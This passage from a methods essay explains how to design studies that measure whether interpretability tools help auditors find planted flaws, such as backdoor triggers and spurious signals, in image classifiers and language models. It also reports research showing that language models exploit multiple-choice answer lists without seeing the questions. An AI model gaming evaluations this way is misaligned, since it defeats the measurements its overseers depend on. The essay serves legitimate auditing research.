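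A much larger study by the same research group, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019), covered 1,417 volunteers from 20 British medical schools. They answered 50 questions in the same order, first by typing an answer and then by choosing from five options. Scores were 21 points higher with options. After typing a wrong answer, students chose the right option 42.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing. Applying the guessing correction to that figure suggests that 28% of the students who could not produce the answer recognized it among the options.

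In both studies, everyone had worked through the question once before choosing from the list. A second look may itself raise scores, in which case the gap would overstate the effect of the options. Sam, Field and colleagues (2018), in *Very-short-answer questions*, addressed this by randomizing which format came first for 299 students and 60 questions. Students still did better with options, but the gap was smaller for those who saw the options first.

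van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, repeated the randomized design with 375 Dutch students, partly because a single group had produced nearly all the earlier evidence. Their results show what happens when the options come first. On a first-year course, students who began with the blank boxes got 57.0% right. Students who had already answered the multiple-choice version got 72.3% right in the blank boxes, slightly more than the 71.2% they had just scored with the options in view. They had evidently carried the answers over. On a second-year course, having seen the options was worth about seven points. An audit study that shows its list before asking for a free answer would have the same problem.

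Mee and colleagues put their questions into a real American exam that usually counted towards students' grades. They assigned formats at random and never showed anyone the same question twice. Students got 80% right with options and 65% without. This is the best single estimate of the gap because the questions were professionally written and the students had good reason to try. The scores also provide another check on the guessing correction. With five options per question, the correction would lower 80% to 75%, which is still ten points above the score without options.

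| Study | Comparison | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues, 2018 | Random order, 60 questions | 69.7% | 52.4% |
| van Wijk and colleagues, first-year course | Students' first format only | 71.2% | 57.0% |
| van Wijk and colleagues, second-year course | Students' first format only | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Mee and colleagues | Random format, 71 questions | 80% | 65% |

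Older studies found smaller effects. Mee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schuwirth and colleagues used matched questions and found a modest but stable advantage for multiple choice. Reliability was almost the same, at 0.88 without options and 0.87 with them, where 1 is perfect. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten concluded from this line of research that the format influences what a test measures less than people tend to think. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites a reported 11-point advantage for multiple choice and suggests that examiners could simply adjust the grades.

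Answer options don't make every question easier by the same amount, so a fixed adjustment won't work. In Mee and colleagues' exam, 13 of the 71 questions were easier without options. Researchers call this negative cueing and usually attribute it to a tempting wrong option, but Mee and colleagues found no sign that a single distractor had drawn in more students on these 13 questions than on the rest. The correlation between a question's difficulty in the two formats was 0.64, so its difficulty with options only roughly predicts its difficulty without them. Van Wijk and colleagues found a similar spread. On one question, 62.5% of students got the typed answer wrong and the multiple-choice answer right, while the median per question was 5% to 23%, depending on the course and the order.

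Options can also show people what kind of answer to give. Mee and colleagues started with 100 questions and had to drop 29 because they became too ambiguous without answer options. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" has many defensible answers until the student sees a list of five laboratory tests. Another question stayed in the exam but became very hard without options. The right answer was that the patient needed no further tests, and students asked for the next step apparently didn't consider that there might not be one. Auditors asked to find the flaw in a sound model could easily make the same mistake, which a "no flaw" option would prevent.

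The exam results make it very likely that a list of options will raise auditors' scores, by an amount that varies from flaw to flaw. However, a gap of 15 to 20 points is a poor guide to the size of the effect in audits. Medical students have studied the answers, while an auditor has to infer a flaw that may be bizarre, which ought to make it harder to think of. The exams also didn't involve a tool, so they didn't measure how options change the uplift from one.

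To measure how much the list changes the tool's uplift, a study needs four groups of auditors: with and without the tool, and with and without the list. The researcher calculates the uplift in each format and subtracts one from the other. With 100 auditors in each group and one answer from each, every group's score has a standard error of at most 5 points, and these combine to give the difference between the two uplifts a standard error of up to 10 points. A study of that size could detect a difference as large as the one for the suggestive images, whose uplift was 0 with a list and 36 points without one. Halving the error takes 400 auditors per group, or 1,600 in all.

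## Building and checking a multiple-choice study

The wrong options can affect a multiple-choice score as much as the tool does, so researchers have to choose and check them carefully. Casper and colleagues published every option in their survey and the score of every tool on every flaw, so readers can see where the list of options helped people, where it misled them, and what the survey could not measure.

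### A survey with 12 planted flaws

Casper and colleagues planted twelve flaws, four each of three kinds, in one image classifier by altering a small part of its training data. For the first four, they pasted a small patch, such as a smiley emoji, into training pictures and changed the labels. For the next four, they redrew pictures in a particular style, such as jellybeans or wood grain, and relabeled them. For the last four, they relabeled photographs that already contained a certain object, such as a fork. Each patch or style affected only about one picture in 3,000, and each object about one in 1,500.

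The survey compared nine tools that produce images, seven from earlier research and two new variants of the most successful of the seven. It left out heat maps, which need a picture that already contains the patch or object. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map tools separately on pictures containing the patch, measuring how well the highlighted area matched it. Most were little or no better than a program that simply marks edges.

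A separate group of 100 people took the survey for each tool, and another 100 took a version covering all nine tools together. Nobody could take the survey twice, because the options in one version would have given away answers in another. Each person answered one question per flaw and an attention check with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed the check.

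Participants read that algorithms had made the images, and then answered "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" For the four objects, the options were words instead of images. So someone who picked "fork" judged only what the images looked like, not what caused the classifier's mistakes.

| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single tool | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
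| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| A tool whose images look like noise | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Expected from random choice | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

People scored 49% overall, but they usually recognized the objects and did worse than random choice on the styles. The styles fooled the classifier more often, on 82% to 100% of test pictures, compared with 31% to 43% for the objects. A flaw can evidently have a strong effect on a model and still be very hard to recognize from a tool's images.

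Showing all nine tools' images together gave the highest average score, but its two-point lead over the best single tool could easily be chance. On each of the 12 questions, at least one tool did better alone than all nine did together. For example, 43% of people chose the elephant-skin style after seeing one tool's images, but only 4% chose it after seeing all the images. Misleading images can apparently outweigh helpful ones. But the combined score is still more realistic, because an auditor who doesn't know the flaw can't tell in advance which tool to trust.

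### Scores far below chance

Of the 108 scores for single tools on single flaws, 25 were between 0% and 4%. If 100 people choose at random among eight options, a score that low should come up about once in 280 questions. The images must have led people to choose a wrong option.

Suppose a tool's images for the fork flaw show a curved piece of shiny metal. Most people will choose "faucet", and hardly anyone will choose "fork". Because the tool has suggested the wrong object, the correction for guessing no longer works and gives a negative result.

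Scores near 12.5% are also ambiguous. Everyone may have guessed, or 12 people may have correctly recognized a fork while 88 were sure they saw a faucet. A tool that leaves everyone guessing tells auditors nothing, but one that produces the second result would lead most of them to look for the wrong object. The share of right answers doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers should publish how many people chose each option.

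The opposite error also occurred. Casper and colleagues describe one tool's images as essentially random noise, yet 45% of viewers correctly identified the jellybean style from them. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other seven options. The same tool averaged 18% over all 12 flaws. With about 1,200 answers, that is clearly above the 12.5% expected from guessing by an ordinary statistical test, but the researchers saw no compelling evidence that the tool worked.

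They warn that their results may depend on the survey's design, because they used only multiple-choice questions and only 12 flaws. They also doubt that failing their test is strong evidence against a tool. The jellybean result suggests being equally cautious about treating a pass as strong evidence for a tool.

The survey also had no group that answered without seeing images. It compared answers only with random choice, so nobody knows whether people would have picked "fork" 12.5% of the time from the list alone.

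### Two-option tests and their control groups

A series of experiments on feature visualizations shows how much a control group can change the conclusion. A feature visualization is a synthesized image meant to show what one unit, one of the thousands of pattern detectors inside a network, responds to most strongly. The participants were not looking for flaws, but they had to interpret the same kind of image as the people in the fork survey.

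In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two new photographs would excite a unit in a network. For reference, people saw nine images that strongly excited the unit and nine that had the opposite effect. They were right 82% of the time when these images were synthesized, 92% when they were ordinary photographs from the network's image collection, and close to 50% when they had no reference images. The tool that synthesized the images was therefore a success compared with no references, but ordinary photographs helped people more.

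A study should compare a tool both with having no tool and with the reasonable alternative that takes the least effort. In the fork survey, that alternative might have been a set of photographs that the classifier wrongly labels as cicadas, which an auditor can find without synthesizing anything.

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy to find out how helpful the images could be at best. One of the two new photographs excited the unit very strongly, and the other did the reverse. Some participants worked by elimination, choosing one photograph because the other obviously belonged with the weak examples. An auditor can't do this without a list of options. The researchers also say they were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph, and could not explain how they had done it. People can apparently pick the right option without being able to say what the unit detects.

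Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference in a second experiment with 23 people. That supports using crowdworkers for matching tasks, although experience may matter more when people have to come up with an explanation themselves.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each with a square, and asked people which copy would still activate the unit more. Anyone who understood what the unit responds to, such as a dog's head, should have been able to tell which square would reduce its activation more.

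People who saw synthesized images got about 67% right, while a control group that saw only the two copies, with no reference images, got 60% right. The synthesized images therefore added about seven points. Comparing with random choice instead would have put the gain at 17 points. Photographs helped just as much as synthesized images.

The control group probably did well because ordinary habits of looking at pictures are useful in this task. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave the right answer 63% of the time, and it required no knowledge of the unit. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) tested a newer way of synthesizing images on the same task and also included a group that saw no visualizations.

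The choice of options mattered even more in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). More than 1,900 crowdworkers answered questions about 767 units in nine image networks. When the references were photographs and the options were two new photographs from the extremes, they were right about 80% of the time. The researchers then repeated the test with slightly less extreme options on two networks, such as replacing the photograph that excites the unit most with one from the 99th percentile, which still excites it more than almost all the others.

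Scores fell sharply, and with synthesized images they dropped almost to 50%. The reference images were the same as before. A researcher who had run only the easy version would have concluded that people understood these units fairly well, when people could recognize only the most extreme examples. A fork question with an elephant as the alternative would have the same weakness as the easy version.

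### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

True-or-false questions have a different problem, which is that people tend to believe explanations. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four tools on 950 crowdworkers. In one task, participants saw a photograph, a classifier's answer and an explanation of the answer, and judged whether the classifier was right. Two of the tools produced heat maps, and the other two matched parts of the photograph to parts of training images. These are the results for photographs of birds:

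| Tool | Right answers that people believed | Wrong answers that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet (matched parts) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (matched parts in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People with GradCAM believed the wrong answers almost as often as the right ones. Someone who looked only at the first column would miss this and think they could recognize a right answer. An audit study that asks people to judge claims about a model's flaws needs plenty of false claims, because a participant who believes every claim would get a perfect score on a test with only true ones. The study should also report separately how often people accept the true claims and the false ones.

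Kim and colleagues also used a four-option task, partly to reduce this bias. Participants saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the right one. People with GradCAM chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely better than the 25% expected from random choice. Even when the classifier was wrong, they could often tell which answer it had picked (53.6%), but not that the answer was a mistake. An auditor needs to notice the mistake, so researchers should include cases where the model fails and score them separately.

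The researchers hid the names of the species so that people couldn't use their own knowledge of birds. They didn't include a group without explanations because, with the names hidden, that group would have had no relevant information. That reasoning holds for unlabeled pictures but not for a list of flaws, because the options have to name the flaws, and the names may contain clues to the answer.

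Researchers can also change a tool when they simplify it for a survey. Kim and colleagues found in pilot studies that ProtoTree's full chain of up to ten decisions overwhelmed people, so they asked participants to make only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study also hid numbers that such models use and sorted the matched parts in a way the models do not. A low score might then reflect the simplified display more than the tool. Researchers should show participants what a real auditor would see, or at least describe every simplification next to the score.

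### Writing the wrong options

Casper and colleagues chose distractors with colors or meanings similar to the right answer, but how similar they were varied by question. The distractors for the fork were mostly metal or kitchen objects, but none had prongs. The distractors for the apple included a goat, clouds and shoes. The distractors for the donut were seven other baked goods, including a muffin and a croissant. Averaged over the nine tools, people got 28% right on the donut question and 43% to 44% on each of the other three objects. The closer distractors may explain part of the gap, although the donut images may simply have been less clear.

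A more systematic method starts with a small open-ended pilot. The researchers show the tool's images to a few dozen people, ask what they see, and use the most common wrong answers as distractors. For the fork, these might be a comb, a rake and a fence. Such answers would also mislead an auditor working without a list, and researchers are unlikely to guess all of them. In the exam study by Cerutti and colleagues, more than half of the wrong answers that students chose from a long menu were missing from the short list.

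The pilot should include every tool in the comparison. If the wrong answers come only from people who used tool A, the list will be full of mistakes that tool A causes, and tool B will look better even if it isn't. Pilot participants should not take the main test, since they have already thought about the answers.

Some popular wrong answers may turn out to be right. A classifier that seems to associate forks with cicadas may actually associate prongs with cicadas, in which case combs would trigger the flaw too. Researchers should test each distractor on the model and drop any that produces the error. For a language model, this means prompting it in the situations each distractor describes.

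The options should also be similar in kind, because people and AI models both notice the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from a school science test, where the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A language model that could not see the question correctly chose the car engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

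For a question about a fork, a good list of options might be a fork, a comb, a rake, a whisk, a hairbrush and a pair of tongs, all handheld tools. For a question about a language model, the options should describe behavior in equal detail. "Adds chocolate to recipes" would stand out among vague options such as "is biased" and "gives bad advice". It would fit better with "ends letters with a proverb" and "recommends the same three novels".

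Options can differ in style as well as content. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found the strongest clues to the right answer in HellaSwag, a test where people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. They advise test designers to write all the options by the same process. In an audit study, the easiest mistake would be to describe the planted flaw carefully, from the researchers' own notes, and write the distractors in a hurry.

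Even with harder distractors, the researcher has to test the finished list of options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared formats on 15 sets of questions and 27 language models. Some of its distractors were wrong answers that 60 other models had given, much like those a pilot would produce. More difficult options did not reliably stop models from exploiting the list, and some models exploited it even more.

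### Adding "none of these"

The study should include a "none of these" option for participants who see only noise. Without it, they have to pick one of the listed answers, which is how noise could score 45% on jellybeans. The option also lets researchers separate images that show nothing from images that show the wrong thing.

A "none of these" option must sometimes be right, or participants will learn to ignore it. For questions with k options, Raman and colleagues describe replacing the right answer with "none of these" in one question out of k, chosen at random, and replacing a wrong answer in the rest. The option is then right as often as a random guess would be, so a participant gains nothing by always choosing it or always avoiding it. They worded it "No other option is correct" because they shuffled the options, so "none of the above" would have made no sense.

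With only 12 flaws, it is better to vary whether the right answer is listed between people than between questions. In a survey with eight options, each person would have a one-in-eight chance on each question of getting the version without the right answer. With 100 participants per tool and 12 questions, that gives about 150 answers where every named option is wrong. The share of these answers in which people still pick a named option shows how often the tool makes people see a flaw that isn't there.

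In the experiments by Raman and colleagues, the option also reduced how much the list helped models, since eliminating the implausible answers no longer guaranteed that a right one was left. However, the option does not make the question open-ended.

### Answering without the evidence

The most direct way to check a list is to give it to people who see neither the tool's output nor the model. Their score is the no-evidence baseline. If it is well above chance, something in the question gives the answer away.

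Even in widely used tests, the answer options alone can help a language model choose correctly. Balepur and colleagues gave four open models from 2023 the options from three popular tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer position. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, where one model got 58.5% right. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models had memorized the tests. On two of the three tests, judging each option separately didn't explain the results either, so the models were probably comparing the options with one another.

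Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models that were current in 2025, and all of them also scored well above chance without the questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of grade-school science questions, which normally have four options. Small models can reveal such clues too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that small models trained on the options alone did well on questions they had not seen before.

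Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a fault. When they read the models' written reasoning, they found some crude tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the question. On the science test, when a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time. A test of general knowledge might reasonably reward these useful skills.

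Researchers studying explanation tools cannot take such a relaxed view, because the score is supposed to measure what auditors learn from the tool. Clever reasoning about the list interferes with that measurement as much as a crude trick does, since both can let an auditor find the flaw without seeing the tool's output. For example, an AI auditor might guess that "adds chocolate to recipes" is the planted flaw because it is the sort of harmless oddity that researchers like to plant. It might also have read about the experiment during training.

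The no-evidence group should resemble the real auditors, since AI models and crowdworkers may notice different clues than auditors do. Researchers can use language models for a quick check before the study. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for shortcuts with a majority vote of three strong models that answer without seeing the question, because a single model's results are noisier. It also considers how the models reached their answers, since a right answer alone does not prove that the options contain a shortcut. With eight options, a majority of three models guessing at random will be right on about 4% of questions, so it is worth repeating the check with the options in a different order.

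If auditors can question the model as well as use the tool, the study needs three groups that all see the same options:

| Group | Can question the model | Sees the tool's output | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | No | No | 40% |
| Model only | Yes | No | 55% |
| Model and tool | Yes | Yes | 70% |

In this invented example with eight options, the third group beats random choice by 57.5 points, but the tool's uplift is only 15. Conversation with the model accounts for another 15, and the list of options for the remaining 27.5. Subtracting the second group's score from the third's gives the right uplift for this list, but a baseline of 40% is still a reason to rewrite the question. If people can answer correctly 90% of the time without evidence, even a perfect tool can add only ten points.

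A no-evidence group will not detect help that the options give only in combination with the tool's output. To measure that, some auditors have to answer without the list. Raman and colleagues define the help from the options as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is the score with k options and A_FT is the score with free answers. The formula looks complicated, but rearranging it gives

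E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The part in square brackets is the expected score if everyone who can't produce the answer guesses at random. E is what the options add beyond lucky guesses. In the exam study by Mee and colleagues, students got 80% right with five options and 65% without options. Random guessing would have raised 65% to 72%, so E is eight percentage points.

It also matters whether auditors reason before or after they see the answer options. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores still predicted free-answer scores well when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored much higher on multiple choice than on free answers. A study can therefore have auditors examine the tool's output and write down their conclusions before they see the options. This works less well when the auditors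 are AI models that always reason before answering, because they will reason again once they see the options.

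## Deciding what auditors are told beforehand

The instructions for an open-ended test can narrow an auditor's search as much as a list of answer options would. For example, an auditor who reads "this classifier may be relying on the tags that hospitals print on X-rays" has been given a single flaw to check for.

The effect of such warnings could explain why demonstrations and user studies of explanation tools have long had conflicting results. In published demonstrations, the tools had exposed flaws such as a classifier's reliance on background snow to recognize wolves. In user studies, people with similar tools often failed to find flaws. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, observed that in the successful cases someone had usually known or suspected the flaw beforehand. They then ran an experiment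 in which they warned only some of the participants.

### Users with and without a warning

A spurious signal is a feature of the input that predicts the right label during training but is unrelated to the real task. For example, a model that estimates age from hand X-rays could learn to rely on a hospital's tag instead of the bones. Adebayo and colleagues planted three such signals: a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They called a model flawed if adding a signal to other pictures changed its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, and sound if no signal did so more than 10% of the time.

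In the user study, 200 people assessed models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad is a heat map averaged over many slightly noisy copies of a picture. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that someone has chosen, such as floppy ears. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on an answer. These were the median ratings:

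| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People conclusively rejected the flawed model only when they had both a warning and the concept activation tool.

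Among people who received no warning, the tools did lower the median rating of the flawed model, from 4 without a tool to 3 with each one, and the differences were statistically significant. But people who saw ranked training pictures also gave the sound model a 3, so they were probably just less enthusiastic about both models.

The warning may also have made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting the flaw. With concept activation, it lowered the median rating by one point for both the flawed and the sound model, so the gap stayed the same. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether the warning had this effect. People who received the warning but saw only predictions rated the flawed model above the sound one, which is probably noise.

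Concept activation also requires someone to list the concepts to test. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference between flawed and sound models in the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist. An auditor who didn't think to test the tag would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

A median rating does not measure how many participants found the flaw. A participant might reject a model because its heat maps look messy, or notice the stripes and recommend the model anyway. To measure discovery, a judge could read the participants' reasons and count how many participants named the planted signal.

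### Explanations of ordinary pictures

Adebayo and colleagues also evaluated the explanations without human viewers, using three measures. For heat maps, each measure scores how similar two images are, with 1 meaning identical.

Known-signal detection compares the flawed model's heat map for a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score means that someone who already has such a picture can use the tool to confirm the flaw.

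The cause-for-concern measure compares the flawed model's heat maps with a sound model's on pictures without the signal. An auditor who hasn't been told about hospital tags may have only such pictures. If the two models' heat maps look alike, they give the auditor no reason to worry.

The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heat maps for pictures that contain the signal. If the maps look alike, the tool would make the sound model look flawed too.

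For the hospital tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.66 on known-signal detection, 0.39 on cause for concern and 0.55 on false alarms. So it could help confirm the flaw, but it also tended to highlight the tag when the model wasn't using it. For the blurred background, its known-signal score was only 0.20, so even an auditor with a warning and the right picture would have seen little sign of the flaw.

The score of 0.39 is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not alert an auditor to an unknown tag. But by their rule of thumb, 0.39 indicates weak similarity, so the two models' maps looked rather different. Readers would need the score for two sound models to know whether the difference was related to the flaw.

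Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, show that such scores can mislead without a baseline. They made heat maps from pure noise and tested them on a simple task with hearts and ovals. The noise maps scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, compared with 1 for perfect heat maps.

### Information that people may not notice

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a classifier replaces the user. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to recognize simple shapes. They trained the classifier on labeled explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell flawed from sound among the remaining 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share it classifies correctly, so chance is 50%.

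Every tool tested beat chance. Heat maps scored 72% to 100%, influential training examples 68% to 89%, and concept-based explanations 57% to 74%. On one set of shapes, the heat maps revealed flawed models at least 98% of the time, even when the picture contained no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. The researchers saw nothing obvious in those heat maps that a person could have used.

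This result shows that the explanations contained information about the flaw, but not that an auditor would notice it. The classifier was trained on 70 models with exactly the flaw it had to detect, a much stronger cue than a sentence of warning. It also only labeled models "flawed" or "sound", without identifying the stripe or the square. A harder test would train the classifier on some signals and test it on others. If it still did well, auditors could use it to warn them of flaws that nobody had described.

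Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, gave their auditing program no examples of flaws. They compared 24 unusual image classifiers with 12 ordinary ones that differed from one another only in their random training seed. For each of five visualization methods, the program measured how far an unusual model's images were from the ordinary models' images. A method counted as detecting the unusual model if the average distance over 50 photographs was greater than for any ordinary model.

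Each method detected at least nine of the ten models with the most drastic changes, such as training on very noisy pictures. The other 14 models behaved normally on most photographs, and the methods often missed them. No method detected the model trained on blurred faces or any of the three trained without a particular class, such as backpacks.

The best method also depended on the flaw. One kind of heat map detected all four models trained on pictures with the class number printed in the corner, but only one of the six with a hidden trigger. A method that generates images of what a layer responds to detected all six models with triggers, but only one of the four trained on pictures with printed numbers. Giving participants the tool that suits the planted flaw therefore hints at what the flaw is.

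Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so failing them is stronger evidence against a tool than passing them is in its favor. Few auditors have a dozen sound copies of a model for comparison. No people viewed the images, although the program's distance measure roughly matches human judgments of similarity.

### Hints that distract from other flaws

People can overlook something large while searching for something else. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists looked for nodules in lung scans. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

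In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students made-up figures for the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotted against each other, the figures formed a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students had three specific hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and was also asked whether anything else stood out. The other group was asked only what it concluded from the data.

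Fourteen of the 19 students with hypotheses missed the gorilla, compared with five of the 14 without. The difference is large, but the experiment had only 33 students. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Wagenmakers and Gronau calculate that the results are about six times more likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla than if it has no effect. They consider this modest evidence and would like to see a larger experiment.

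In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) compare the design to a magician's misdirection. They argue that nobody explores data without some expectation, and that people told to look for something unusual would presumably find the gorilla. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply that distraction was the point of the experiment, and that the gorilla was just a way to record whether students had plotted the data.

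The two sides largely agree on the design of an audit study, because both expect the wording of the task to affect what auditors find. Instructions such as "look for something unusual" and "test these three hypotheses" both give auditors a cue.

The warning in the study by Adebayo and colleagues was accurate, but an auditor's suspicions may be wrong. A study could therefore give one group a plausible but mistaken hint, such as telling them the background might matter when the planted flaw is a tag. Comparing this group with auditors who received no hint would show how many fewer flaws auditors find when they start with a wrong suspicion. Running the comparison with and without the tool would show whether it helps auditors abandon that suspicion.

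### Telling auditors that a flaw exists

Auditors may learn from the instructions that a flaw exists, even if the instructions don't specify what kind. Knowing this changes how much evidence they demand before they report something.

Psychologists have studied this effect in searches for weapons in luggage and tumors in scans. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening in North America finds cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women, while half the images in a standard laboratory search contain a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

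*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had found one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professional searchers showed no significant advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

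Signal detection theory can also show how an auditor's reluctance to report flaws affects an audit. d′ is the distance between the average evidence for flawed models and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations. The auditor reports a flaw when the evidence exceeds a threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average for sound models. With a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, the auditor misses 7% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 31% of sound ones. If the auditor expects flaws to be rare and raises the threshold to 1.5, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%, even though the tool's output is the same.

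The threshold also affects uplift. Suppose that auditors without the tool have a d′ of 1:

| Auditor's expectation | Flaws found without the tool | Flaws found with the tool | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw is likely (threshold 0.5) | 69% | 93% | 24 points |
| A flaw is unlikely (threshold 1.5) | 31% | 69% | 38 points |

In this example, leading auditors to expect a flaw raises both scores but makes the tool look less useful. With other thresholds, it could make the tool look more useful, so researchers cannot correct for the cue afterwards by subtracting a fixed amount.

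The comparison with visual search has limits. Searchers make hundreds of quick decisions about a target they can describe, while an auditor may spend days on one model without knowing what to look for. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention, which may not explain misses by AI agents. But expectations probably shift an auditor's threshold too.

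Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. If few of the models in an audit study have flaws, researchers should probably wait until the end to tell participants how they did.

A company might try to keep its auditors alert by planting flaws in their routine work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea with students searching for letters. The students found more of the rare targets in ordinary displays when the researchers inserted extra displays that always contained a target and pointed it out afterwards. But when students had to look for two letters and all the inserted displays contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other.

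Practice examples could have the same effect in an audit study. If participants practice on a classifier that mislabels pictures of forks, they may then look for other objects and pay less attention to colors or backgrounds. Researchers can use several kinds of flaw for practice, or teach participants to use the tool on a task that involves no flaw.

### What to reveal and what to withhold

Participants should know what a real auditor would know in the situation the study is meant to represent. The table applies this rule to three common situations.

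| Information | Audit before release | Investigation of a complaint | Check for a listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's purpose and what counts as a flaw | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal |
| How the tool works and its usual errors | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal |
| Whether this model has a flaw | Withhold | Reveal | Withhold |
| The affected class or behavior | Withhold | Reveal | Reveal |
| The suspected cause | Withhold | Withhold | Reveal, if the risk specifies one |
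| The number of flaws | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

For an audit before release, the instructions might read: "This model may have one flaw, several or none. Report anything its developer would want to fix, or report that you found nothing." This defines the task without giving away the kind of flaw, which "report any hidden trigger" would do. Some of the models should have no flaws, or the instructions would be misleading.

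People still form expectations when information is withheld. Felin and colleagues point out that participants who suspect a trick may ignore the stated task and look for whatever the experimenters have hidden. Someone who signs up for a study of AI flaws will probably expect to find a flaw, and an AI agent may draw the same conclusion from a prompt about auditing. Researchers can ask participants afterwards how many of the models they had expected to be flawed, then check whether those who expected more flawed models also reported more.

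Auditors with and without the tool should receive the same hints, including any that come with the tool. If the tool's menu offers "hospital tag" as a concept to test, the control group should see the same list of concepts. Otherwise the measured uplift will include the benefit of reading the menu.

To measure how much a piece of information helps, researchers can randomly decide who receives it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their warning. A cheaper method is to reveal information in stages. Auditors answer first with no hints, again after learning that the model has a flaw, and again after learning which class it affects. The stages have to run from less information to more, just as a free answer has to come before a list of options. Some of the improvement in later stages may come from the extra time auditors have spent on the model. Researchers can estimate this effect with a control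 group that gets the same time and number of attempts but no hints.

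## Running an open-ended study

Once researchers have decided what to tell auditors, they have to withhold everything else. They also need a control group, enough auditors to measure an effect, and a record of the ideas each auditor had during the audit.

### Choosing and hiding the flaw

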